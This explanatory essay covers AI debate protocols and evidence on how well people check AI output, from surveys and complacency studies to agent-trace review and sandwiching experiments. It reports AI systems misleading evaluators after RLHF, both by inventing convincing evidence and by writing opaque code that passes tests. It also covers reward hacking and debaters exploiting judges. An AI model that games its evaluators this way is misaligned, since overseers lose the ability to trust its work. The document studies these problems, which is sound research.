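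People disagree about many things, so the method also has a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction. This version saves effort only when small changes in the judgements would barely change the conclusion. The honest debater must also be good at predicting people's judgements.

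The main difficulty is writing out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a person could check may be far too long to write down, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

Prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, works without the full argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The further off he is, the larger her reward, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

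Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among four, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Alice can do no better than pick one at random, and she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 6 points. Hiding a flaw no longer helps Alice, because she can't find it either.

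In return, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. If she can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she loses. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could rule out a lot of useful work. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds only on average across many questions. It also requires Bob to do more computing than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims. This term is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error that the original definition of stability caused in the main theorem.

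*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support her claim, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her claim, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he has about a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one of the 66 at random.

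If Alice lists only 50 supporting papers, a single false example could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Sensitivity, written ρ, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. When checking each paper requires a further debate of the same kind, and so on for *d* levels:

*chance of exposing a false claim in one debate ≥ (1/ρ)^d*

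With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. Repeating the debate about 190 times would expose it 95% of the time, whereas checking everything at the bottom of the argument would take 970,299 judgements. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better on the same argument.

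All these forms of debate need an honest opponent that can keep up with the liar. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find it particularly worrying to assume that one of the two systems is truthful. They return to a single prover, but only for problems where the result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. If a false result needs more than 10% of those judgements to be false, 29 random spot checks will catch at least one false judgement more than 95% of the time. Interactive proofs check the mechanical steps that connect the judgements to the result.

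### When the judge makes mistakes

The debate proofs treat human judgement as the standard of truth, at least for the small questions that end a debate, but real judges have biases. Irving and colleagues worried that if one debater opened with a falsehood the judge already believed, nothing the other said would help. They also imagined a judge checking one line of a proof thousands of pages long, full of terms the judge had never seen. It is hard to predict how well people would do at this, although debate did make human judges more accurate in the trials reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

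Mistakes by the judge may matter most during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to use the judge's verdicts to learn how it decides. In ordinary learning, each wrong label causes the learner to make roughly one extra mistake. In debate, Lechner and colleagues can construct cases where each wrong verdict causes as many extra mistakes as they like.

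They also found problems that two competing debaters never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The earlier theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but training may not find it.

### Tasks without a short check

Multiplying 89 by 97 is enough to check that they are factors of 8,633, because it is clear exactly what counts as an answer. People often can't specify what they want from AI that precisely. One example, from the discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is choosing the best fridge for one's own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write those values down precisely. Even a mathematical proof that one fridge was best wouldn't help, because the buyer couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were right.

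Software has a milder version of the same problem. A program can sometimes prove that a contractor's code meets a formal specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code. If the customer leaves a security requirement out of the specification, the code can be unsafe even when the proof is correct. Proof checkers in mathematics have the same limit, since they confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant.

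Sometimes there is no good way to check work even after the outcome is known. In another of the examples, a product works only if all 100 people who build it do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one small part doesn't know whether that part caused the failure. Finding out would itself be a large and expensive project.

Open-ended plans are even harder to check. A novice can't tell whether a single move by a superhuman Go program is good, but can let two copies of the program finish the game and count the score. A company can't play out a ten-year strategy against everything its competitors might do, so a reviewer has to anticipate their moves, which is much of the work of devising a strategy in the first place. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, draws a similar distinction in mathematics teaching between limited checks that take little effort and checks that take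 nearly as much competence as doing the work. A student can check an integral by differentiating it, but needs to know a good deal about modelling epidemics to judge whether an equation is a sensible model of one.

### Whether checking is generally easier

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, is the best-known defender of the view that evaluation is generally easier than generation. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a second AI pointing out a possible bug, which a person can confirm much more easily than they could have found it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* extends the principle to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If it holds there, people can hand much of this research to AI and check the results.

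John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is badly wrong. He says that when he thoroughly researches almost any object in his house, he finds flaws that he would have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same problem with alignment research that people delegate to AI.

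The best reply is that Christiano claims only that checking work is easier than producing it. A fridge may have hidden flaws, but finding them is still easier than building a better fridge. A checker can also reject work that is too hard to check. A reviewer who can't follow a piece of code can ask for a simpler version, and needs to find only one good version they understand rather than be able to judge every possible program.

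This works only if reviewers can tell when they don't understand the work well enough to judge it. The danger is work that seems clear but is wrong. People writing their own code can stick to methods they understand, but reviewers have to judge whatever they are given. Training an AI to win reviewers' approval also rewards any flaw that they reliably miss.

Checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard, so the comparison doesn't settle whether delegation is safe. People get by with mediocre fridges, but one missed flaw in the design of a superintelligent system might cause a disaster. Leike's example is the strongest part of the optimistic case because it gives the reviewer a specific claim to examine. But it still depends on the second AI finding the flaw and being willing to report it. Debate relies on the same assumption about Bob.

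### Claims that can stay checkable

The theory supports the idea that verification could last for claims that people can state precisely and break into checkable steps. A checker can still expose false factors by multiplying them, even when the prover is superintelligent, and the guarantee behind IP = PSPACE holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Debate could extend this to some claims that depend on human judgement, provided that the judge is right about the small questions, an honest debater can keep up with a dishonest one, and the argument is either fully written out or still holds despite a few errors.

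There is no such guarantee for a business strategy, a political decision or a research programme whose goals nobody can specify exactly. People may still judge these well, especially with help from other AI systems, but no theorem rules out an AI that makes mistakes no person could recognise.

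## Surveys and experiments on checking an AI that is usually right

The proofs about debate assume a judge who carefully checks whatever step the debaters put forward. Surveys are the easiest way to find out whether people check carefully, or at all, but they only record what people say about their own habits.

### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, with a sample that matched the population. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. The survey also included an open question about whether, why and how people check its output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes. Only 13% said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

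A quarter checked AI output by comparing it with other sources, often through a search engine. About another 11% checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted something they already knew. People who didn't check said that they only used AI for unimportant things, that checking defeated the purpose of a fast tool, or that they trusted it. Some had checked at first but stopped after using AI for a while, as Stein expected. They had already stopped by May 2025, when major errors were still common.

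Professionals also complain about the time checking takes. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Kelley and colleagues, knowledge workers said they checked AI output against the sources it cited or against independent ones. They also said a lack of time limited how critically they could think at work.

People who say they check may still do it badly. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months, giving them four mathematical problems each time. By the third round 96% of participants used AI every day, up from 52% in the first. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem, a simple percentage, to 48% on the hardest, which involved finding the best solution under several constraints. On the hardest problem, the share of people who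 believed the answer was right exceeded the share who had it right by about 35 percentage points. Fewer people thought they could prove the answer than believed it, so some apparently knew they were taking it on trust.

The study is too small to support much more than that. Its three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, not all of them the same people. It also had no comparison group working without AI, and harder problems would have lowered accuracy anyway.

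### Whether meeting errors makes people check

Levy's argument requires that AI errors cause people to make a habit of checking. The survey that comes closest to showing this is in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), for which John, Singh and Panachakel asked 380 law students in India how often they manually check AI-generated citations. Students who had met several fabricated citations averaged 4.2 out of 5, and students who had never met one averaged 2.8.

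A fabricated citation looks just like a real one until somebody looks it up, so students who check more will find more fakes. A link between finding errors and checking therefore does not by itself show that finding errors teaches people to check. Suppose three students each receive 100 citations, of which five are fake. One has always looked up 80% of citations and will find about four of the fakes. Another has always looked up 20% and will find about one. The third looks up none and will truthfully report never having found a fake. A survey of these students would find a strong link between finding errors and checking, although no error had changed anybody's behaviour.

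Other explanations are possible. Students who use AI for serious legal research have more chances to come across a fake and more reason to look for one, and students with some training may do both. John and colleagues acknowledge that their survey, which asked volunteers about their own behaviour at a single point in time, cannot establish a cause.

An error also makes people more careful only if they recognize it as one. John and colleagues tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law in early 2026, and asked each chatbot to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. All 19 of Meta AI's wrong answers came with a confidence of 9 or 10, as did nine of Perplexity's 14 and four of ChatGPT's seven. The instructions demanded a definitive verdict, which may have raised the ratings, but a student who relied on the ratings would have had little warning of the errors.

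Unrecognised errors may even make people less critical. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered experiments in which people chose a medication after reading standard information and a reply from an AI. The researchers varied the severity of the hallucinations in the reply. In the second experiment, which had 242 participants, people who saw stronger hallucinations evaluated the reply less critically and relied less on the original evidence when they explained their choice. In the first, a made-up causal mechanism was especially likely to leave people confused about which information came from which source, and the false material was useful to them because it supplied reasons.

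### Attention to a steady machine

Researchers tested how people supervise machines long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they also had to catch any it missed.

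For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures. But when monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was.

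The participants could see the failures but missed them because they were busy with something else and nothing prompted them to check the machine. This was neglect, in the sense used earlier. Office workers who check an AI's drafts nearly always have other work too. The result also suggests that people are less prone to neglect when errors are erratic than when they come at a steady rate. That is a problem for Levy if developers make their systems more consistent as well as more accurate.

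*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand. The paper also notes that complacency affects both experts and novices.

### Rare targets

Checking an AI that is usually right means searching for errors that are usually absent, and people are bad at this kind of search even when they have nothing else to do. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found it in radiologists,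 airport screeners and drivers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with signal detection theory. Each item a person looks at arouses some suspicion, which is higher on average for real targets, and the person reports a target when the suspicion passes a threshold. When targets become rare, people can still tell them from harmless items about as well, but they raise the threshold. They may also stop searching sooner.

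For example, suppose that a person's suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless items and on 2.5 for targets, measured in standard deviations. With the threshold at 1, the person misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless items. Raising the threshold to 2 increases misses to 31% and reduces false alarms to 2%.

Raising the threshold isn't stupid. If *d* is the distance between the two curves and *p* is the share of items that are targets, then a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set

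*threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d*

When 1% of items are targets, this threshold is about 3.1, and the person will miss 72% of the targets. A lower threshold would catch more targets, but it would add an even larger number of false alarms among the other 99% of items. By this standard, people in Wolfe's experiment caught more targets than they needed to. The standard is wrong for airports and hospitals, because missing a bomb or a tumour is far worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

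Although people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, they miss fewer in total. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, people would find 465 targets and miss 35 when half of the images contain one, but would find only seven and miss three when 1% do. If checking AI output works in the same way, fewer errors will get through as AI improves, but less of that reliability will come from human checking.

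### Feedback and extra reviewers

In several of the tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, including matching unfamiliar faces and spotting road hazards, the prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right. The feedback repeatedly showed them that "nothing there" was the correct answer, and they adjusted. A user who looks up every citation an AI gives and finds that nearly all of them are real gets the same kind of feedback, while someone who accepts the AI's answers and never learns whether they were right may not.

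Feedback can also push people the other way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell. The blasts were rare, as an AI's errors are, though the participants were not checking an AI.

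Participants got no feedback on two thirds of the images, 20% of which showed blasts. On the remaining third, they saw the right answer after responding, and the researchers varied the share that showed blasts. When that share was also 20%, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts on the images without feedback. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Like the planted errors described earlier, the higher share gives the checker more to find than the ordinary work would.

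Adding reviewers is a less dependable remedy. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students missed 51.1% of blasts when only 10% of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting helps when each person is more likely than not to be right, because the majority outvotes the few who are wrong, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

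Votes did help in the field experiment, but groups of nine people answering yes or no still missed 28% of the blasts with the 20% feedback. The best result with that feedback came from asking people for probabilities and correcting their answers statistically, first for each person and then for the group. This cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The correction worked because the researchers already knew the right answers for a third of the images. An employer who wants to do the same with AI output would have to build up a similar collection of cases with known answers.

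*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts to get people to find more rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing them to respond more slowly. Only an occasional burst of images with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms. One reason people keep missing rare targets may be that their minds wander unintentionally. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for common or rare targets, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, telling reviewers to slow down will not help, because it gives their minds more time to wander.

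### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The experiments so far leave open whether a better AI can make the final decisions worse, as the contracting paradox allows. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the résumés from an international test of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real mathematical ability. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

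He randomly gave them no AI, or one of three AIs that they were told were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. After 12 practice résumés with feedback, the remaining 32 counted. These are the results, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per résumé | How often they followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds | – |
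| 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds | 85% |

In the table, recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those with no AI and only one percentage point worse than those with the 75% AI. A gap at least that large would turn up by chance about half the time even if the two AIs had the same effect (p = 0.52). These results don't support Ethan Mollick's statement in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none at all. They also don't support the common claim that the experiment proves good AI makes people careless and therefore worse at their jobs.

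Dell'Acqua's case for a difference depends on a second measure, which combines each decision and the recruiter's confidence in it into a score on a ten-point scale. Recruiters averaged about 7.4 with the 75% AI and 7.2 with the 85% AI, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls. The result for time is much stronger: recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each résumé than the other recruiters, though they did not clearly open more of the information in it.

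Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the recruiters saw different descriptions of the two AIs as well as different percentages. They read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Perhaps the wording mattered more than the percentages, in which case a less favorable description of the better AI might have kept the recruiters more attentive.

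Collins's main objection is that the recruiters reduced accuracy by not deferring to the AI enough. The 85% AI would have scored 85% by itself, but the recruiters who used it scored about 74%. Only the group with the nearly perfect AI matched 85%, and that was still about 14 points below what its AI would have scored alone.

The table allows a rough estimate of how many AI errors the recruiters fixed and how many mistakes they introduced. With only two possible decisions, overruling a wrong recommendation always produced the right answer, and overruling a right one always produced a mistake. Recruiters with the 85% AI must have corrected about half of its errors, but they also overruled about 22% of its correct recommendations. For every 100 résumés, they fixed roughly eight errors and introduced 18. With the 75% AI, they fixed about 24 and introduced about 23. That would mean they caught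 nearly all of the weaker AI's errors, which is hard to believe of people who were only 72% accurate alone, so the exact split may be off. But if it is even roughly right, recruiters with the 85% AI made more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by carelessly accepting bad advice.

### When adding a reviewer helps

The same bookkeeping applies to any reviewer who can overrule an AI. If *p* is the AI's error rate, the reviewer improves accuracy only when

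*p × share of errors corrected > (1 − p) × share of right answers spoiled*

As the AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct, while the number of right answers they could spoil hardly changes. If the AI errs 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 70% of errors can spoil up to 7.8% of the right answers before review lowers overall accuracy. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the limit is 0.7%, or about one right answer in 141.

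The imaginary searcher with the threshold at 2 would fail this test, catching 69% of targets but raising false alarms on 2.3% of harmless items. If that person reviewed the answers of an AI that errs 1% of the time, about 2.6 in every 100 would be wrong after the review, compared with one before it.

Checking could therefore stop improving the result even while people still do it diligently. However, the calculation assumes that the reviewer overrules the AI as soon as something looks wrong. A reviewer who first looks up a suspicious citation will usually find that it is real, so the false alarm wastes a few minutes but doesn't introduce a mistake. Dell'Acqua's recruiters couldn't check in this way, because nothing on the résumé could confirm an applicant's mathematical ability. Reviewers are therefore most likely to make the result worse when they have only their own judgement to weigh against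 the AI's.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Decision-making tasks typically showed losses, while content-creation tasks showed greater gains.

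The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the average result today could well be worse. But most of the arrangements tested weren't designed to make checking easy. The average also measures only accuracy, and there are other reasons to keep a person involved, such as having someone answerable for the decision.

### Checking an agent's work

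Checking an AI agent's work takes much more reading than checking a yes-or-no recommendation. The agent may visit dozens of web pages, and it usually leaves a trace, a record of its steps with screenshots and explanations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people use these traces. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants from a large technology company.

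In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common mistake, made six times, was estimating the youth price when the agent couldn't find it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got to the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

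The researchers then tested three ways of summarising a trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants realised it 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the ranking is tentative. Many participants who accepted wrong answers said that the agent's steps looked reasonable, or much like what they would have done themselves, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number off the page.

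For the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the relevant screenshots and text. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one.

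The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers they rejected with the old one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. With only 12 participants, this was the only statistically significant difference, and only barely. The researchers think the new display's green ticks may have contributed to the increase. These appeared beside each requirement the agent marked as met, even when it was wrong.

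Unlike ordinary users, these participants knew that their job was to judge the answer, could browse the web freely, had about five minutes for each task, and saw wrong answers half the time. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, which the rarity of errors can't explain. Long traces are hard to check even for people who are trying, so some of the failure is probably closer to inability than to neglect.

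### How far errors protect people

Levy's first premise, that errors make people check, holds in a limited form. Some respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey said they check because they have caught AI making mistakes. The best causal evidence comes from Dell'Acqua's experiment, which assigned AIs to recruiters at random. Recruiters who believed their AI was wrong a quarter of the time spent an extra ten seconds on each résumé.

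But the effect disappeared at the next level of quality. Recruiters whose AI was wrong about 15% of the time spent no longer on a résumé than recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong. The recruiters had also read the AI's error rate in their instructions, whereas most people have to guess it from the errors they notice. The best current chatbots are wrong less than 15% of the time on many everyday questions. If other work resembles screening résumés, AI may already be wrong too rarely to keep people alert, but still often enough to need checking.

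The evidence is weaker for the other premise, that people who check will find the errors. People do catch some rare errors, and Wolfe's searchers still found 70% of their targets when only 1% of the pictures contained one. But they were looking for a recognisable object in a picture they could take in at a glance. A wrong price in an agent's trace is harder to find, and people told to look for such errors caught only 13 out of 24.

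## Experiments on judging work the checker could not have produced

Work beyond the checker's own ability is hard to check, and this kind of checking is also hard to study because researchers need the right answers to score the checkers. The usual solution is to recruit people who know less than the AI does and have experts supply the right answers. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. If people with no medical training can get reliable medical answers from an AI without asking a doctor, perhaps doctors could use the same method on an AI that knows more than they do. Methods for judging AI work that people could not judge alone are called scalable oversight.

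### The first trial

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried the design on an early AI assistant from Anthropic. Participants chatted with the assistant while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a 5,000-word short story that participants couldn't read in the five minutes allowed. Only ten people took part, five for each kind of question.

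| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the AI did better than the AI alone and better than they did on their own. The table leaves out one person from each group who did better unaided than the AI. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the AI worked, an advantage nobody will have with a superintelligent system.

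A team can score higher than either of its members without the person judging any of the AI's answers, so the result does not by itself show that people can tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55% overall, and the AI is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the AI otherwise, they score 76%. Participants did try to judge the AI's answers, some by asking for quotations from the story that they could search for, and others by restarting the conversation for each option to see whether the AI contradicted itself.

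*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right than those who had one or none. This is only suggestive, since people presumably talk for longer about harder questions. But if the explanation is correct, the advantage will shrink as AI improves, because there will be fewer questions that the person can answer and the AI can't.

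### When the person has nothing to add

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer themselves. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the AI's initial answer was right for exactly three of the four questions each person saw. Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the AI and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its initial answers.

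Questioning did expose some errors. Participants chose the right option in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI gave the right answer when they asked. In another 40, about a fifth of all the AI's errors, they questioned it well enough to catch a contradiction or piece the answer together from several replies. Such questioning would be less useful against an AI that told a false story consistently.

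More time and money didn't help in a second experiment, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and did about 20 minutes of online research. They earned at least $17.50 per question and spent about 1,700 hours on research in total. They were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 gave only its answer, and 73% when it also suggested what to look up, so they did no better than if they had copied its answers. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

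Neglect is an unlikely explanation, because the participants had time to check and used it. They lacked the knowledge to benefit from checking. The experiment shows that someone can check conscientiously and feel reassured without contributing anything. Experts might have done much better, so it doesn't show that the answers were impossible to check.

### Training that rewards approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward errors that people miss. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

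Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on human evaluators. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. These are the shares of wrong outputs that evaluators approved:

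| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, with general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, and the evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Their faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

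*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems with the training setup. The software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted human ratings was not given the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general ratings, using a newer model, complete passages and other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained higher ratings at the expense of accuracy. The researchers did not repeat the tests on people.

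The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers, so training can produce persuasive errors that nobody asked for. But the size of the increase is poor evidence about ordinary training, in which the model usually has enough information to be right. The faulty setup may be better evidence about what happens when a judge cannot recognise a correct answer and so can reward only persuasiveness. A superhuman AI could give correct answers, which Wen and colleagues' model usually could not, but the judge might reward a convincing false answer just as highly.

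### Debate in front of human judges

In theory, debate should help people judge work they could not have produced, because an opponent can point out flaws the judge would miss. In earlier trials, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't help consistently when everyone had the same information.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Other judges questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and half the time it argued for the false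 one. The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. The published percentages imply that 92 of them judged an ordinary debate and 80 questioned a single AI.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The judges who questioned a single AI went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. This is encouraging for debate, but the judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random changes of mind would have brought them closer to it. Their final score is not clearly better than chance either, since 92 coin tosses would give a result at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

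Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' votes and weighted them by confidence. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were also more reliable than the rest, and 74% of them were right. A supervisor could therefore act on the confident verdicts and investigate the others, though about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

The "weaker AI models" in the title were much better judges than the people. Without debate or instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time. Debate raised this to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% with debate, although that drop could be chance. The AI judges may have learned about the topics in training, so their lead doesn't mean they were better at evaluating arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar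 gap on claims about COVID-19, with 70.1% accuracy for people who judged debates and 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

Human judges may still have a role even if AI judges are more accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a study with more than 420 participants, says value judgements still need people, particularly in unfamiliar situations where an AI can't reliably determine what humans want. But it also says researchers have yet to identify the specific tasks where human judgement improves on the best models.

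Debate can also be part of training, before any person sees the work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, this reduced reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Debate training hasn't removed the incentive to mislead, though. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

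### AI reviewers of papers and code

In Leike's example, an AI points out a possible bug for a person to confirm. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for research papers built on this principle. One copy of GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and another tries to remove the false alarms. Across 2,500 published AI papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

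The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To find out how much the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60.0% of them. If the planted errors were about as hard to find as the natural ones, these figures suggest that the average paper contains about six and a half errors, of which the checker would find four and miss two or three.

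All the papers had already been through peer review, so the checker found mistakes that human reviewers had missed or hadn't mentioned. Most were minor, and peer reviewers spend much of their time on other questions, such as whether the work is new or important. Nobody gave human reviewers the same 90 planted errors, so the study doesn't show how much better people would do with the checker than without it. The checker's own developers confirmed its flags.

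Still, five good flags out of six is a useful rate, and a false alarm wastes only the time needed to reject it. The danger is automation bias, because a checker who relied on the flags alone would have a 40% chance of missing a paper's only serious error, judging by the planted errors.

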